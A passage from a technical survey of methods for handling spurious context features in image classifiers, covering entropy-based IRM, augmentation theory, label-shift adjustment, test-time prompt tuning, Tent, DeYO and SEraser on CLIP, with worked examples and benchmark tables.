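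$$H(Z\mid Y)\ge H(Z_{\text{inv}}\mid Y)+b^2\big[H(Z_{\text{sp}}\mid Y)-H(Z_{\text{inv}}\mid Y)\big]$$

The bracket is positive by assumption, so the entropy is lowest when $b=0$, which means the mixture no longer contains the shortcut. The theorem doesn't apply if both features are Gaussian, because all Gaussian variables with variance 1 have the same entropy.

Nguyen and colleagues take the assumption to mean that invariant features cluster more tightly within each class. Watermarks are a counterexample because the same few characters vary much less than the cartons they appear with. Lowering the entropy would therefore favour the watermark.

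The method adds this entropy to the IRM objective, so it needs labels and several environments. On ten-class coloured digits, with colours independent of the label in the test data, its accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 71.8% for the best alternatives. On two-class digits its accuracy was only 17.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In that dataset, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour matches it more often in training, so colour is the less uncertain feature and the assumption is false.

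IRM also failed here, with 16.5%, although it did well on similar digits in Lin and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that settings in this comparison were selected by their accuracy on the training environments, where relying on colour helps.

### Augmented views that change only the style

An augmented view adds information a single photograph lacks. If recolouring an image leaves the animal unchanged, the two images together show that colour can vary independently of the animal. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) works out what an encoder can learn from many such pairs without labels.

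In this model, a smooth, invertible function $f$ produces each image from content $c$ and style $s$, so that $x=f(c,s)$. The augmentation keeps $c$ and changes a random selection of the style variables, giving $\tilde{x}=f(c,\tilde{s})$. Each style variable must have some chance of changing, and it must be able to change in any direction from its current value. The model allows style to depend on content, which matters for photographs because an animal's species affects where people photograph it.

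An encoder $g$ turns each image into as many numbers between 0 and 1 as there are content variables. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde{x})\|^2-H(g(x))$$

The first term rewards giving both views the same representation. An encoder could do this by giving every image the same representation, so the second term rewards spreading the representations out. Here, too, the entropy is not that of the predictions, and training raises it.

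The proof has three steps:

1. Some encoder reaches the lowest possible value of the objective. It reads off the content and rescales it to be uniformly distributed. Both views then have the same representation, and no distribution on this range has a higher entropy. Any other encoder that reaches the minimum must share these two properties.
2. Suppose such an encoder also responded to a style variable. The augmentation sometimes changes that variable, so the two views would sometimes have different representations, which contradicts step 1.
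3. The representation therefore depends on content alone. Because it is uniformly distributed, it must also be an invertible function of the content, so it has lost none of it.

With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the representation thus contains all the content and nothing else. But "content" means whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged, so it depends on which augmentation is chosen. Most crops of a photo of a duck on a lake contain water, and if every view does, the water counts as content along with the duck.

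von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on computer-generated images of seven kinds of object, for which they knew the position, lighting and colours. They trained encoders on different kinds of views and measured how well simple models could recover the class and the background's hue from the representation. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing the class gives about 0.14.

| How the views differ | Class | Background hue |
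|---|---|---|
| Large crops | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| New positions set in the image generator | 1.00 | 0.97 |

When the researchers moved the object in the image generator, the encoder kept information about both the class and the background, as the theorem predicts. When they cropped the finished images instead, the encoder kept the background but lost most or all of the information about the class. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that the encoder used shortcuts, and note that edits to a finished image often change several properties at once, which can violate the theorem's conditions.

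Colour distortion solved the problem here because the only thing to remove from the background was its hue. A lake recoloured purple still has waves, reflections and a shoreline. To make the whole background count as style, the augmentation would have to replace it, which requires knowing which part of the image is background. Colour distortion can also remove part of the content, as it would if two species differed mainly in colour.

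*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that heavy augmentation led to lower average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds than ordinary flips and crops did. The drop was larger on a dataset of four dog breeds in front of six kinds of background. Accuracy on the validation data was about the same with and without heavy augmentation, so the drop was not simply due to underfitting. The paper's hypothesis is that these augmentations strengthen the bias towards the background.

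The same difficulty arises with sound. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested classifiers that learn a new sound from one or five examples. Masking blocks of time and frequency during training gave only limited and inconsistent gains when the background sounds changed. A mask that hides one second of rain leaves the rain in the rest of the recording.

The theorem also describes training an encoder on many images. Shu and colleagues' single-image prompt tuning keeps the encoders fixed and rewards confident predictions that agree across views of one picture, so the guarantee does not apply to it. But crops can fail here for the same reason, because if the beach appears in every view, the model can predict "crab" for all of them.

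### Adjusting to new combinations of class and context

In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) keep the context rather than trying to remove it. They assume that images of a given class in a given context look the same at test time as in training, and that only the frequencies of the class-context combinations change. With $x$ for the image, $y$ for the class and $z$ for the context, $p(x\mid y,z)$ stays fixed while $p(y,z)$ may change.

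This extends an older assumption called label shift, under which only the class frequencies change. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) mentions criticism that label shift is too narrow for common adaptation tasks. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) gives a medical example of the broader assumption. An illness may become more common in some age groups than in others, while its symptoms at any given age stay the same. A new variant with milder symptoms would violate the assumption.

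Writing $m$ for a pair $(y,z)$, the method of Sun and colleagues works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on labelled data to predict the pair, which gives $p_s(m\mid x)$. Calibrate it, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.
2. Count how often each pair occurs in the training data, which gives $p_s(m)$. Use these frequencies as the first guess $\pi_m$ for the new data.
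3. For each unlabelled image $x_n$, compute the probability of each pair under the current guess:

$$r_n(m)=\frac{\pi_m\,p_s(m\mid x_n)/p_s(m)}{\sum_{m'}\pi_{m'}\,p_s(m'\mid x_n)/p_s(m')}$$

4. Replace $\pi_m$ with the average of $r_n(m)$ over all the images, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the frequencies settle.
5. Recompute $r_n(m)$ with the final frequencies and add up the probabilities over contexts to get the probability of each class.

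Steps 3 and 4 are an instance of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model with hidden variables. It works here because the new images are a mixture of known components in unknown proportions. The proportions are identifiable if the components are linearly independent, meaning that none equals a weighted sum of the others, with negative weights allowed. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) includes the same requirement for the class distributions in its conditions for identifiability.

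In the shape and colour example, suppose someone knows that shape still matches the class 80% of the time, whatever the colour. Of the new images, 16% show round red objects and 34% show square red ones. The unknowns are the shares of all images that show red objects of class A and of class B:

$$0.8\,P(A,\text{red})+0.2\,P(B,\text{red})=0.16$$
$$0.2\,P(A,\text{red})+0.8\,P(B,\text{red})=0.34$$

The solution is $P(A,\text{red})=0.1$ and $P(B,\text{red})=0.4$. Red used to indicate class A with 80% probability and now indicates class B with the same probability. The iterative procedure's estimate of $P(A,\text{red})$ starts at the training value of 0.40, then falls to 0.32, 0.25 and 0.19 as it approaches 0.10.

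The unlabelled images showed that colour had reversed only when combined with the assumption that shape was the stable feature. The researcher could instead have assumed that colour still matched the class 80% of the time, and the images would have fit that assumption perfectly too. The same table would then have given $P(A,\text{round})=0.1$ and $P(B,\text{round})=0.4$, and the method would have classified round blue objects as B, with 94% confidence, instead of as A.

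The procedure also needs a batch of images. With a single image, the best-fitting frequencies put all the weight on the pair that fits that image best. Sun and colleagues used batches of 64 or 512 images for coloured digits, and accuracy was higher with the larger batch.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves a related result that doesn't need context labels. It starts from an invariant feature, which the paper calls stable. The stable feature must be informative, and it must be independent of the unstable feature within each class. The method uses the stable feature to produce pseudo-labels $\hat{Y}$, learns how the unstable feature relates to them, and corrects for their errors:

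$$P(Y=1\mid X_U)=\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1\mid X_U)+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}$$

where $X_U$ is the unstable feature and $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ are the accuracies of the pseudo-labels on the two classes. In the example, 32% of red objects are round. If shape provides the pseudo-labels, with 80% accuracy, the probability that a red object belongs to class A is $(0.32+0.8-1)/0.6$, or 20%, as before. The stable feature needn't be very accurate. If it is only slightly better than guessing, the method needs more unlabelled data but can still learn the correct relation.

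In a simulation, the stable feature was right 75% of the time, while the unstable one was right 95% and 70% of the time in two training environments but only 10% of the time in the test data. Ordinary training reached 9.9% accuracy, and adding ordinary pseudo-labels didn't improve it, because those labels came from a classifier that already relied on the unstable feature. The new method reached 89.2%, close to the optimum of 90%. It did almost as well in a second simulation that violated the independence condition, so that condition may be stricter than necessary. On a medical image dataset, however, all the methods performed about equally well after careful tuning. The method also still learns the stable feature, which is the hard part, from labelled data in several environments.

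### Why one might keep the context

Sun and colleagues argue that discarding the context wastes information, using a medical test as their example. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a test gives the correct result for 90% of people with a disease and 90% of people without it. After a positive result, the probability of disease is 8% in a group where 1% of people have it, but 69% in a group where 20% do. A patient's group does not cause the disease, but a doctor who ignored it would often misjudge the risk. Similarly, a blurred bird on a lake is probably a waterbird if most birds on that lake are.

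They tested the idea on chest X-rays, predicting fluid around the lungs with the patient's sex as the context. The classifiers were trained on data in which the two were strongly linked, and the test sets ranged from a strong link in one direction to a strong link in the other. The classifier with ordinary training got steadily worse as the link in the test set moved away from its training value. Methods that ignored the context performed about equally well on every test set. The adjusted classifier matched them when sex and fluid were unrelated and beat them when the two were linked in either direction.

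On Waterbirds, average accuracy was 95.2% with the adjustment and 93.2% with ordinary training. A version trained as if all combinations were equally common, without adapting to the test data, had a worst-group accuracy of 88.4%, compared with 85.8% for ordinary training. On a dataset of online comments, where the most common combination was even more common in the test data, average accuracy was 85.0% with the adjustment and 88.0% with ordinary training.

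This is a good case for adjusting to context when the aim is accuracy, but the adjustment does not make the model rely on the object. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that using a feature such as a patient's sex may be unacceptable or forbidden in some settings, even if it improves predictions. Their method also needs context labels during training, although a preliminary experiment gave good results with up to 90% of those labels missing.

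### What the unlabelled data can check

Unlabelled data can sometimes show that an assumption is false. If shape is 80% reliable for every combination of class and colour, then between 20% and 80% of red objects must be round. A batch in which 90% of red objects were round would rule the assumption out. But any value in the allowed range fits perfectly, including the 32% in the example, so a good fit is no evidence that shape is the stable feature.

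More detailed measurements allow stricter checks. In the sensor example from Jhawar and Wang, the average reading could not distinguish a sensor offset from a change in class frequencies. If the classes form separate peaks, the full distribution can, because an offset moves the peaks while a change in frequencies alters only their heights. But even the full distribution does not show whether the peaks correspond to birds or to backgrounds.

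| Assumption | Can unlabelled data test it? | Typical violation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-training: the context is unrelated to the class in the new data | No, because the relation involves the labels | The old link persists, or it reverses, as with spiders on beaches |
| Self-training: the causal feature forms clusters and the context does not | Partly; clusters may be visible, but not what they represent | Land and water backgrounds form their own clusters |
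| Self-training: the initial classifier relies mostly on the causal feature | No; a classifier that follows the shortcut can be just as confident | The shortcut was almost perfect in training |
| Conditional entropy: the invariant feature is less uncertain within each class | No, because measuring it requires labels | A watermark varies less than the objects it appears on |
| Augmentation: the views change all of the style and none of the content | Partly; one can measure what changes, but not what ought to change | Crops keep the water, or colour distortion hides the difference between two species |
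| Label shift over pairs: images of each class and context look the same as before | It can sometimes be rejected, but never confirmed | A new camera, or a disease with milder symptoms |
| Stable feature: its relation to the class has not changed | Only extreme changes are detectable | Shape became unreliable, but the researcher assumed that colour had |

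## Tuning for confident predictions when shortcuts are planted

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), the single-image method of Shu and colleagues, has none of these guarantees. It changes the prompt to make CLIP's predictions more confident, which helps only if the most confident predictions are based on the object. Researchers can check this on test sets with planted shortcuts, where they know which context misleads the model.

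### One step on one image

For each image, TPT works as follows:

1. Take 63 random crops, resize them, and add the original image, which gives 64 views.
2. Classify every view with the prompt "a photo of a" and compute the entropy of each prediction.
3. Keep the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, which is about six.
4. Average the predicted probabilities of those views.
5. Take one gradient step on the prompt to lower the entropy of that average.
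6. Classify the original image with the new prompt.
7. Restore the old prompt before the next image arrives.

In symbols, with $V$ for the prompt, $A_i(x)$ for the views, $N=64$ and $\rho=0.1$, the average is

$$\tilde p_V(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{\rho N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[H(p_i)\le\tau]\;p_V(y\mid A_i(x))$$

where the bracket equals 1 for the views that pass the entropy cut-off $\tau$ and 0 for the others.

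TPT averages the views' predictions and then computes the entropy of the average. If two views are completely certain of different classes, each prediction has zero entropy, but their average is an even split, which has high entropy. The tuning step therefore favours agreement between views as well as confidence.

Step 3 filters the crops because a random crop may cut out the object. Shu and colleagues expect CLIP's prediction on such a crop to have low confidence, so they discard low-confidence crops. On ImageNet and four variants of it, the filter raised average accuracy by 1.4 points, and keeping the 10% of crops with the most confident predictions worked best. But the filter also keeps a crop without the object if the prediction on it is confident. Ma and colleagues identify this as TPT's weak point, because the method relies on the assumption that confident views show invariant features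 and uncertain views show spurious ones.

### When the most confident crop shows the desert

Suppose the image shows a deer in a desert, and the classes are "deer" and "camel". With invented numbers, the 64 views might look like this:

| View | Number | Probability of deer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sand | 10 | 5% | 0.20 |
| Only the deer | 20 | 85% | 0.42 |
| Deer and sand, including the original | 34 | 55% | 0.69 |

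CLIP correctly classifies the original image as a deer. The average over all 64 views gives deer 57%, so lowering the entropy of that average would push the prediction towards deer. But the filter keeps six views of sand, whose average gives camel 95%, so the gradient step makes camel more likely. All the views share one prompt, so the step also affects the original image, which contains plenty of sand. With deer at only 55% there, a small change can switch the prediction to camel.

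If CLIP had assigned 97% to deer on the close-ups, the filter would have kept the close-ups instead, and the same algorithm would have reinforced the right answer. The outcome depends on whether the object or the context produces the more confident prediction.

Ma and colleagues tested TPT on Waterbirds and on their two sets of generated images of animals in swapped surroundings, using CLIP with the smaller image encoder. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

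| Test set | CLIP | CLIP with TPT | CLIP, background masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 40.04% | 34.38% | 51.53% |
| Camels and deer | 66.40% | 55.33% | 87.20% |
| Spiders and crabs | 42.00% | 72.53% | 90.40% |

They attribute TPT's weak results to the mechanism above and show an example in which CLIP is more confident about the desert than about the animal. They don't explain why TPT raised worst-group accuracy by 30 points on spiders and crabs.

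The most likely reason is that close-ups of the spider produced more confident predictions than views of the beach, so the filter kept the close-ups. With the background masked, CLIP recognises camels and deer nearly as well as spiders, yet TPT did harm on camels and deer. The two sets must therefore differ in something besides how well CLIP recognises the animals, such as how strongly the background alone suggests a class. Sand dunes may suggest a camel more strongly than a beach suggests a crab. The spiders may also fill more of the frame, so that more crops isolate them.

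A less favourable explanation is that TPT made "spider" more likely for every image. Average accuracy rose from 66.00% to 83.53%. If the two classes have the same number of images, the better class scored 90% before TPT and about 95% after it. Both classes may have improved, but the figures would be the same if spiders had risen from 42% to 95% while crabs fell from 90% to 73%. Accuracy for each class would show which happened, and a record of which crops the filter kept would show whether they contained the animal.

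### Which confident predictions do harm

TPT's filter is one version of the common idea of adapting only on predictions that look trustworthy. In *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) derive a condition under which adapting on a single image makes a classifier worse, no matter how confident the prediction is.

They consider a linear classifier for two classes, $+1$ and $-1$, whose inputs are already separated into features such as object and context. An input with features $v$ gets the score $a=\theta\cdot v$, where $\theta$ holds the weights. The probability of class $+1$ is $p=1/(1+e^{-a})$, and the prediction $\hat y$ is the sign of $a$. The derivation has four steps:

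1. The slope of the entropy with respect to the score is $-a\,p(1-p)$. Lowering the entropy therefore pushes the score further from zero, in the direction of the current prediction.
2. Each weight affects the score in proportion to its feature. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ thus changes the weights by $\Delta\theta=c\,\hat y\,v$, with $c=\eta\,|a|\,p(1-p)$.
3. The score of any other image, with features $v'$, changes by $c\,\hat y\,v\cdot v'$.
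4. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average features of the two classes in the test data. The gap between the classes' average scores then changes by $c\,\hat y\,v\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)$.

Since $c$ is positive, the image is harmful, in the sense that it reduces the gap, if

$$\hat y\,v\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)<0$$

For example, let the weights be 1 on the object and 2 on the context, so the classifier relies mostly on the context. Let the difference between the class averages be $(0.4,-0.6)$, which means that the object still indicates the class in the test data but the context has reversed. Two inputs, both predicted positive, have opposite effects:

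| Features (object, context) | Score | Probability of $+1$ | Entropy | $\hat y\,v\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.9) | 2.1 | 0.89 | 0.34 | −0.42, harmful |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.48 | +0.18, helpful |

The harmful input has the lower entropy because the classifier's large weight on context makes it confident whenever the context is strong. Before adaptation, the gap between the average scores is $0.4-1.2=-0.8$, so the classes are already in the wrong order. With a learning rate of 1, a step on the first input moves the gap to −0.89, and a step on the second moves it to −0.76. Adding both steps gives −0.85, which is worse than the starting gap.

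The condition doesn't depend on the input's true label. If the first input belongs to class $+1$, the prediction is confident and correct, yet the step adds three times as much weight to the context as to the object. Removing wrong predictions would therefore not remove every harmful step.

No one can check the condition on unlabelled images either, because it depends on the class averages. Swapping the two class names in the test data leaves every image unchanged but turns the difference into $(-0.4,0.6)$, which makes the first input helpful and the second harmful. This is the same problem as with shape and colour, except that the question is now which images to learn from rather than which feature to trust.

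The derivation covers one step of a linear model and concerns average scores, which can move closer together without changing any prediction. Still, Lee and colleagues found a matching pattern in a deep network. They divided the worst group of Waterbirds into quarters by entropy, and the quarter with the most confident predictions had the lowest accuracy. Wang and colleagues found the opposite on corrupted images.

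### What Tent and its successors do to the worst group

Lee and colleagues compared their own method, DeYO, with several others on Waterbirds and on coloured digits. The digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other, so shape determines the label. Colour matches the class 80% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test data. Among the other methods, EATA and SAR are successors of Tent that skip high-entropy predictions. Like TPT, MEMO averages predictions over altered copies of one image, but it adapts the whole network instead of a prompt. SENTRY selects images by whether their predictions stay the same under such alterations.

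| Method | Digits, average | Digits, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.40% | 20.05% | 83.16% | 64.90% |
| Tent | 57.06% | 9.80% | 82.95% | 54.14% |
| EATA | 60.81% | 17.98% | 82.38% | 52.38% |
| SAR | 58.37% | 12.36% | 82.60% | 53.41% |
| MEMO | 63.77% | 6.23% | 82.34% | 50.47% |
| SENTRY | 63.23% | 15.78% | 85.77% | 60.90% |
| DeYO | 78.24% | 67.39% | 87.42% | 73.92% |

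Every method except DeYO lowered worst-group accuracy on both datasets. The averages on Waterbirds barely show this drop. Tent lost 0.2 points on average but almost 11 in the worst group, and SENTRY raised average accuracy while lowering worst-group accuracy.

EATA and SAR, which skip uncertain predictions, both did slightly worse than Tent on Waterbirds. This may be because an entropy filter can keep harmful inputs and skip helpful ones. DeYO, which also has an entropy filter, sets the cut-off at half of the maximum entropy, or 0.35 for two classes. Of the two inputs above, it would keep the harmful one, which has an entropy of 0.34, and skip the helpful one, at 0.48.

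The same objective works well when the images are only corrupted. In the same study, Tent raised average accuracy on the most heavily corrupted version of ImageNet from 18.0% to 43.1%, and EATA reached 47.8%.

### Shuffling the image to test for shape

DeYO is short for "Destroy Your Object". It adds a second test, which asks whether the prediction depends on the object's shape. The method cuts the image into a grid of four by four patches, shuffles them, and classifies the result $x'$. It then measures how much probability the original prediction has lost:

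$$\text{PLPD}=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x')$$

PLPD, or "pseudo-label probability difference", is how much the probability of the model's predicted label drops when the image is shuffled. DeYO learns only from images whose drop exceeds a threshold, which was 0.5 on Waterbirds. Suppose a model gives "waterbird" a probability of 95% for a bird on a lake. If the shuffled image still gets 90%, the model probably recognised the water, which survives shuffling. The drop is 0.05, so DeYO does not learn from the image. If the probability falls to 30%, the drop is 0.65, and DeYO uses the image.

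DeYO lowers the entropy of the images that pass both tests, and gives each one the weight

$$\alpha=e^{H_0-H}+e^{\text{PLPD}}$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $H_0$ is a constant. Images with confident, shape-dependent predictions thus count for more. Like Tent, the method adjusts only the normalisation layers.

Lee and colleagues' variations show that much of the gain comes from destroying the object's shape. When they replaced shuffling with changes that preserve the object, such as rotation and altered contrast, worst-group accuracy was 60.75% on Waterbirds and 4.19% on the digits, both below the scores without adaptation. Shuffling individual pixels, which makes the background unrecognisable too, gave 65.42% on Waterbirds. Covering the centre of the image gave 73.55%, nearly as good as shuffling patches, but that works because the birds in Waterbirds are in the centre.

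The entropy filter did not help on Waterbirds, where removing it while keeping both terms of the weight raised DeYO's score from 73.14% to 75.95%. But entropy was informative on ImageNet with added noise. Among images with a low PLPD, the model correctly classified 33.5% of those with low entropy and 9.9% of those with high entropy. Its accuracy was highest, at 49.1%, on images with low entropy and a high PLPD.

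Lee and colleagues used a PLPD threshold of 0.3 for the standard corruption test, 0.5 for the two planted shortcuts and 0.2 elsewhere. They also switched off the entropy filter for the digits and raised the learning rate fivefold for Waterbirds. The exact threshold doesn't seem critical, since any value from 0.2 to 0.7 gave between 71.7% and 74.8% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, but a threshold of zero gave 58.8%.

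The choice of shape itself matters more. Lee and colleagues assume that shape stays tied to the label, partly because human vision relies on it. This assumption picks one of the two cases that unlabelled data cannot separate, and it suits birds and digits. In Lin and colleagues' mirror version of the coloured digits, where colour is causal, DeYO would tend to select images whose predictions depend on shape, and so strengthen the shortcut.

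Texture causes a similar problem. A model can tell "fibrous" material from "porous" material using small patches, which shuffling leaves intact. Its correct predictions would have a low PLPD, so DeYO would ignore them. The same applies to two bird species that differ only in feather colour. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the test is less useful when accurate predictions rest on local features. A prediction based on context could also pass the test if the context has a shape that shuffling breaks up, such as a shoreline or a skyline.

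### Why lowering entropy helps at first and harms later

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested how much Tent depends on the model's initial predictions being correct. They ran Tent on ImageNet pictures with added noise, and accuracy on separate pictures with the same noise rose by 12.38 points. Then they removed the 45% of images that the model had initially classified correctly, leaving only images it had got wrong. The gain was still 10.50 points. When they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses, the gain was still 7.88 points.

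Correct initial predictions therefore can't be the main reason that lowering entropy works on corrupted images. Press and colleagues found another explanation in the embeddings, the vectors the network computes before it picks a class. Lowering entropy makes these vectors form tighter, more separate clusters. At first, the clusters stay close to the embeddings of each class's clean training images, and accuracy rises. After many more steps, they drift away, and the final layer, which Tent does not retrain, no longer fits them.

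They followed the process for 50,000 steps on three collections of corrupted images. The clusters became more distinct in over 98% of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling. Tighter clusters went with larger gains while accuracy was rising (a correlation of 0.70), and greater distance from the training images went with larger losses once it was falling (−0.79). The turning point varied between datasets, so no fixed number of steps is safe for all.

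This account is based on corruptions, and planted shortcuts can cause harm sooner. Most waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set appear on water, so the network's typical waterbird embedding may reflect the water as well as the bird. A waterbird on land can then start out closer to the landbirds, and tighter clusters would pull it further towards them. This can happen without the embeddings drifting away from the training images. One pass through the Waterbirds test set in batches of 64 takes only about 90 steps, so long-term drift is an unlikely reason for Tent's loss of 11 points. Stopping early would not help much if the first steps already go in the wrong direction. TPT can't drift because it resets after a single step, yet it still lost accuracy on two of the three test sets.

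Press and colleagues also use adaptation to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled data. They count the predictions that change as the model adapts, giving more weight to those that were initially confident, and convert the total into an accuracy using a curve fitted on labelled datasets. Across 23 datasets, the estimate was off by 5.75 points on average and 21.6 points at worst. On a set of images with altered backgrounds, the error was 6.9 points.

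That could serve as a useful warning, but it can't detect every reversed shortcut. In the shape and colour example, the same predictions would change regardless of which feature was causal, so the estimate would be the same.

### A repair based on remembered predictions

*Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same problem in TPT, whose objective lowers entropy whether or not the prediction is correct. In one example, CLIP correctly recognised a petunia with 40% confidence, but after TPT it answered "garden phlox" with 91% confidence. In another, TPT changed the correct answer, "schooner", at 54% to "ketch", a different type of sailing boat, at 84%.

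Their repair gives the model a memory of earlier test images. For each new image, the method takes the most confident views and lets them vote on a class. It stores the image's vector under that class, together with the lowest entropy among the views that voted for it. Each class has room for three images, and a more confident newcomer replaces the least confident of the three. The average of the stored vectors, $k_c$, then serves as an example of class $c$. An image with vector $z$ receives an addition to its score for that class of

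$$\lambda\,e^{-\gamma(1-z\cdot k_c)}$$

which is largest when the image closely resembles the stored ones. The constants $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the size of the addition and how quickly it fades. The method also gives more weight to views that resemble the other views, and encourages the text and image vectors to stay consistent with their original versions. It still tunes by lowering entropy, but on these corrected scores.

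The method's accuracy averaged 65.25% over four variants of ImageNet, compared with 60.81% for TPT, and 68.93% over ten other datasets, compared with 65.10%. Without the memory and the other corrections, the method still scored 64.57% and 67.08%, so much of the improvement comes from its other parts. These include class descriptions written with the help of GPT-4, a language model, and trainable adjustments to both the text and the image vectors. The memory alone added 0.25 points on the ImageNet variants and 1.19 on the other datasets.

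On the one texture dataset among the ten, accuracy rose from 47.75% with TPT to 52.88%. The repair does not assume that shape is causal, so it can help where DeYO's shuffling test would discard the relevant images. But without that assumption, it has no way to tell an object from its context. Its memory consists of the model's own confident predictions. None of the 15 datasets in the study has a planted shortcut.

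In the deer example, the six views of sand would give "camel" with an entropy of 0.20, and the deer's image would probably be stored in memory as a camel. The next deer in a desert would then get a higher camel score because it resembles the first. TPT would make the same mistake on the first deer, but it would start afresh on the second. Weighting the views by similarity wouldn't prevent the error, because the filter would already have removed the views that show the deer.

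## Tuning a prompt to ignore suspected context

Confidence alone does not identify which part of a picture is the deer and which is the desert. SEraser ("Spurious Feature Eraser"), the method of Ma and colleagues, supplies this information through extra images. It takes a picture, or a piece of one, that should show only context, and tunes the prompt until CLIP assigns roughly equal probability to each class for that image. CLIP then classifies the original picture with the tuned prompt.

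The premise is that CLIP already has the causal features and fails because the context outweighs them. If that is right, a better prompt is enough, and CLIP doesn't need retraining.

### What masking the background shows

The main evidence for the premise is that CLIP's accuracy on spiders on beaches rose from 42% to 90% when Ma and colleagues blanked out everything outside a box around each animal. They drew the boxes with Segment Anything (SAM), a model from Meta that outlines objects in pictures. They gave it the text "the animals in the image", which fits spiders and crabs equally well.

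This intervention removes the beach but keeps the animal, and the answer changes, so the beach must have caused most of the errors on these pictures. But the premise also requires the vector of the intact picture to contain information about the spider, because SEraser has to work with that vector. The masked picture is encoded separately and produces a different one. If the encoder discarded the information about the spider when it processed the beach, no prompt can recover it. The 90% result also doesn't show that CLIP recognised the spider by its shape, since it could have used anything inside the box.

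On Waterbirds, masking raised worst-group accuracy by only 11 points. The model still misclassified almost half of the images in that group with most of the background removed. Either the masks were poor or the background caused only some of the errors.

In *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, Zawish and Davy (2026) tried masking on eight datasets, with a larger CLIP-type model and a simpler segmenter that groups similar image patches. They also dropped half the patches to save computation. The table gives worst-group accuracy for six of the datasets.

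| Dataset | Possible shortcut | Full image | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 50.8% | 67.3% |
| UrbanCars | Background | 22.8% | 40.3% |
| CelebA (celebrities) | Gender, visible in the face | 79.6% | 64.7% |
| MetaShifts | Eleven kinds of scene | 86.7% | 52.2% |
| ImageNet-9 | Backgrounds swapped at random | 87.5% | 26.3% |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | None planted | 52.6% | 0.0% |

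Masking alone gave 66.5%, 39.3% and 65.2% in the first three rows, so dropping patches did not cause the changes there. The collapse on pets is probably a segmentation failure. One breed was left with no correct answers, which would happen if the mask removed the cat. Removing only the cat's surroundings couldn't have so large an effect.

Zawish and Davy also report that on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the background matches a general text such as "a photo of a bird" better than the object does. Their procedure nearly guarantees this result, so it is weak evidence for what causes the shortcut. On datasets where they expect a background shortcut, they label the group of patches that matches the text least as the object. On CelebA, they reverse the rule. They propose the sign of the difference between the two matches as a label-free test of whether masking will help, and the test was right for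 seven of the eight datasets. But it may have succeeded largely because they already knew where each shortcut was.

### From a confident prediction to an undecided one

With a segmented background, SEraser works as follows:

1. Separate the test image into foreground and background, and use the background as the auxiliary image.
2. Classify the auxiliary image with the prompt "a photo of a".
3. Adjust the prompt to bring that prediction closer to an even split between the classes.
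4. At the same time, lower the entropy of the prediction on the foreground, using randomly altered copies of the image.
5. Classify the original, unmasked image with the tuned prompt.

Step 3 minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. With $\hat P_e$ for the prediction on the auxiliary image and $q$ for the uniform distribution over $K$ classes, it is

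$$\mathcal{L}_e=\mathrm{KL}(\hat P_e\,\|\,q)=\sum_k \hat p_k\log\frac{\hat p_k}{1/K}=\log K-H(\hat P_e)$$

Minimising the loss is therefore the same as maximising entropy. For a beach that CLIP classifies as a crab with 88% confidence, the loss is $0.69-0.37$, or about 0.33, and it reaches zero when the confidence is 50%.

Step 4 prevents a useless solution to step 3. If the prompt gave "spider" and "crab" the same text vector, CLIP would assign them equal probability on the beach, but also on every other picture. Step 4 rules this out by lowering the entropy on the foreground. This also brings back the weakness of TPT on a smaller scale, because it strengthens whatever answer CLIP already gives for the foreground, including "crab" for the roughly 10% of spiders that CLIP still misclassifies without the beach.

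### What an even split does to the vectors

Let $b$ be the vector of the auxiliary image and $t_k$ the text vector of class $k$, all scaled to length 1. CLIP's probabilities are equal only if $t_k\cdot b$ is the same for every class, which means that

$$(t_j-t_k)\cdot b=0\quad\text{for all } j,k$$

The difference between any two text vectors is then at right angles to the context. Suppose that the vector of the whole picture is roughly a mixture of an object part and a context part, $v\approx\alpha o+\beta b$. Writing $w$ for the spider vector minus the crab vector, the gap between the two classes is

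$$w\cdot v\approx\alpha\,w\cdot o+\beta\,w\cdot b$$

When $w\cdot b=0$, only the object counts.

In this example with invented numbers, the first coordinate stands for the animal's shape and the second for the beach. The picture is $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and the original text difference is $w=(0.04,\,-0.06)$. The gap is $0.024-0.048=-0.024$, which gives crab a probability of 92% at CLIP's usual temperature. The smallest change to $w$ that makes CLIP give both labels equal probability on the beach alone, $b=(0,1)$, sets the second coordinate of $w$ to zero. The gap on the picture then becomes $+0.024$, which gives spider 92%.

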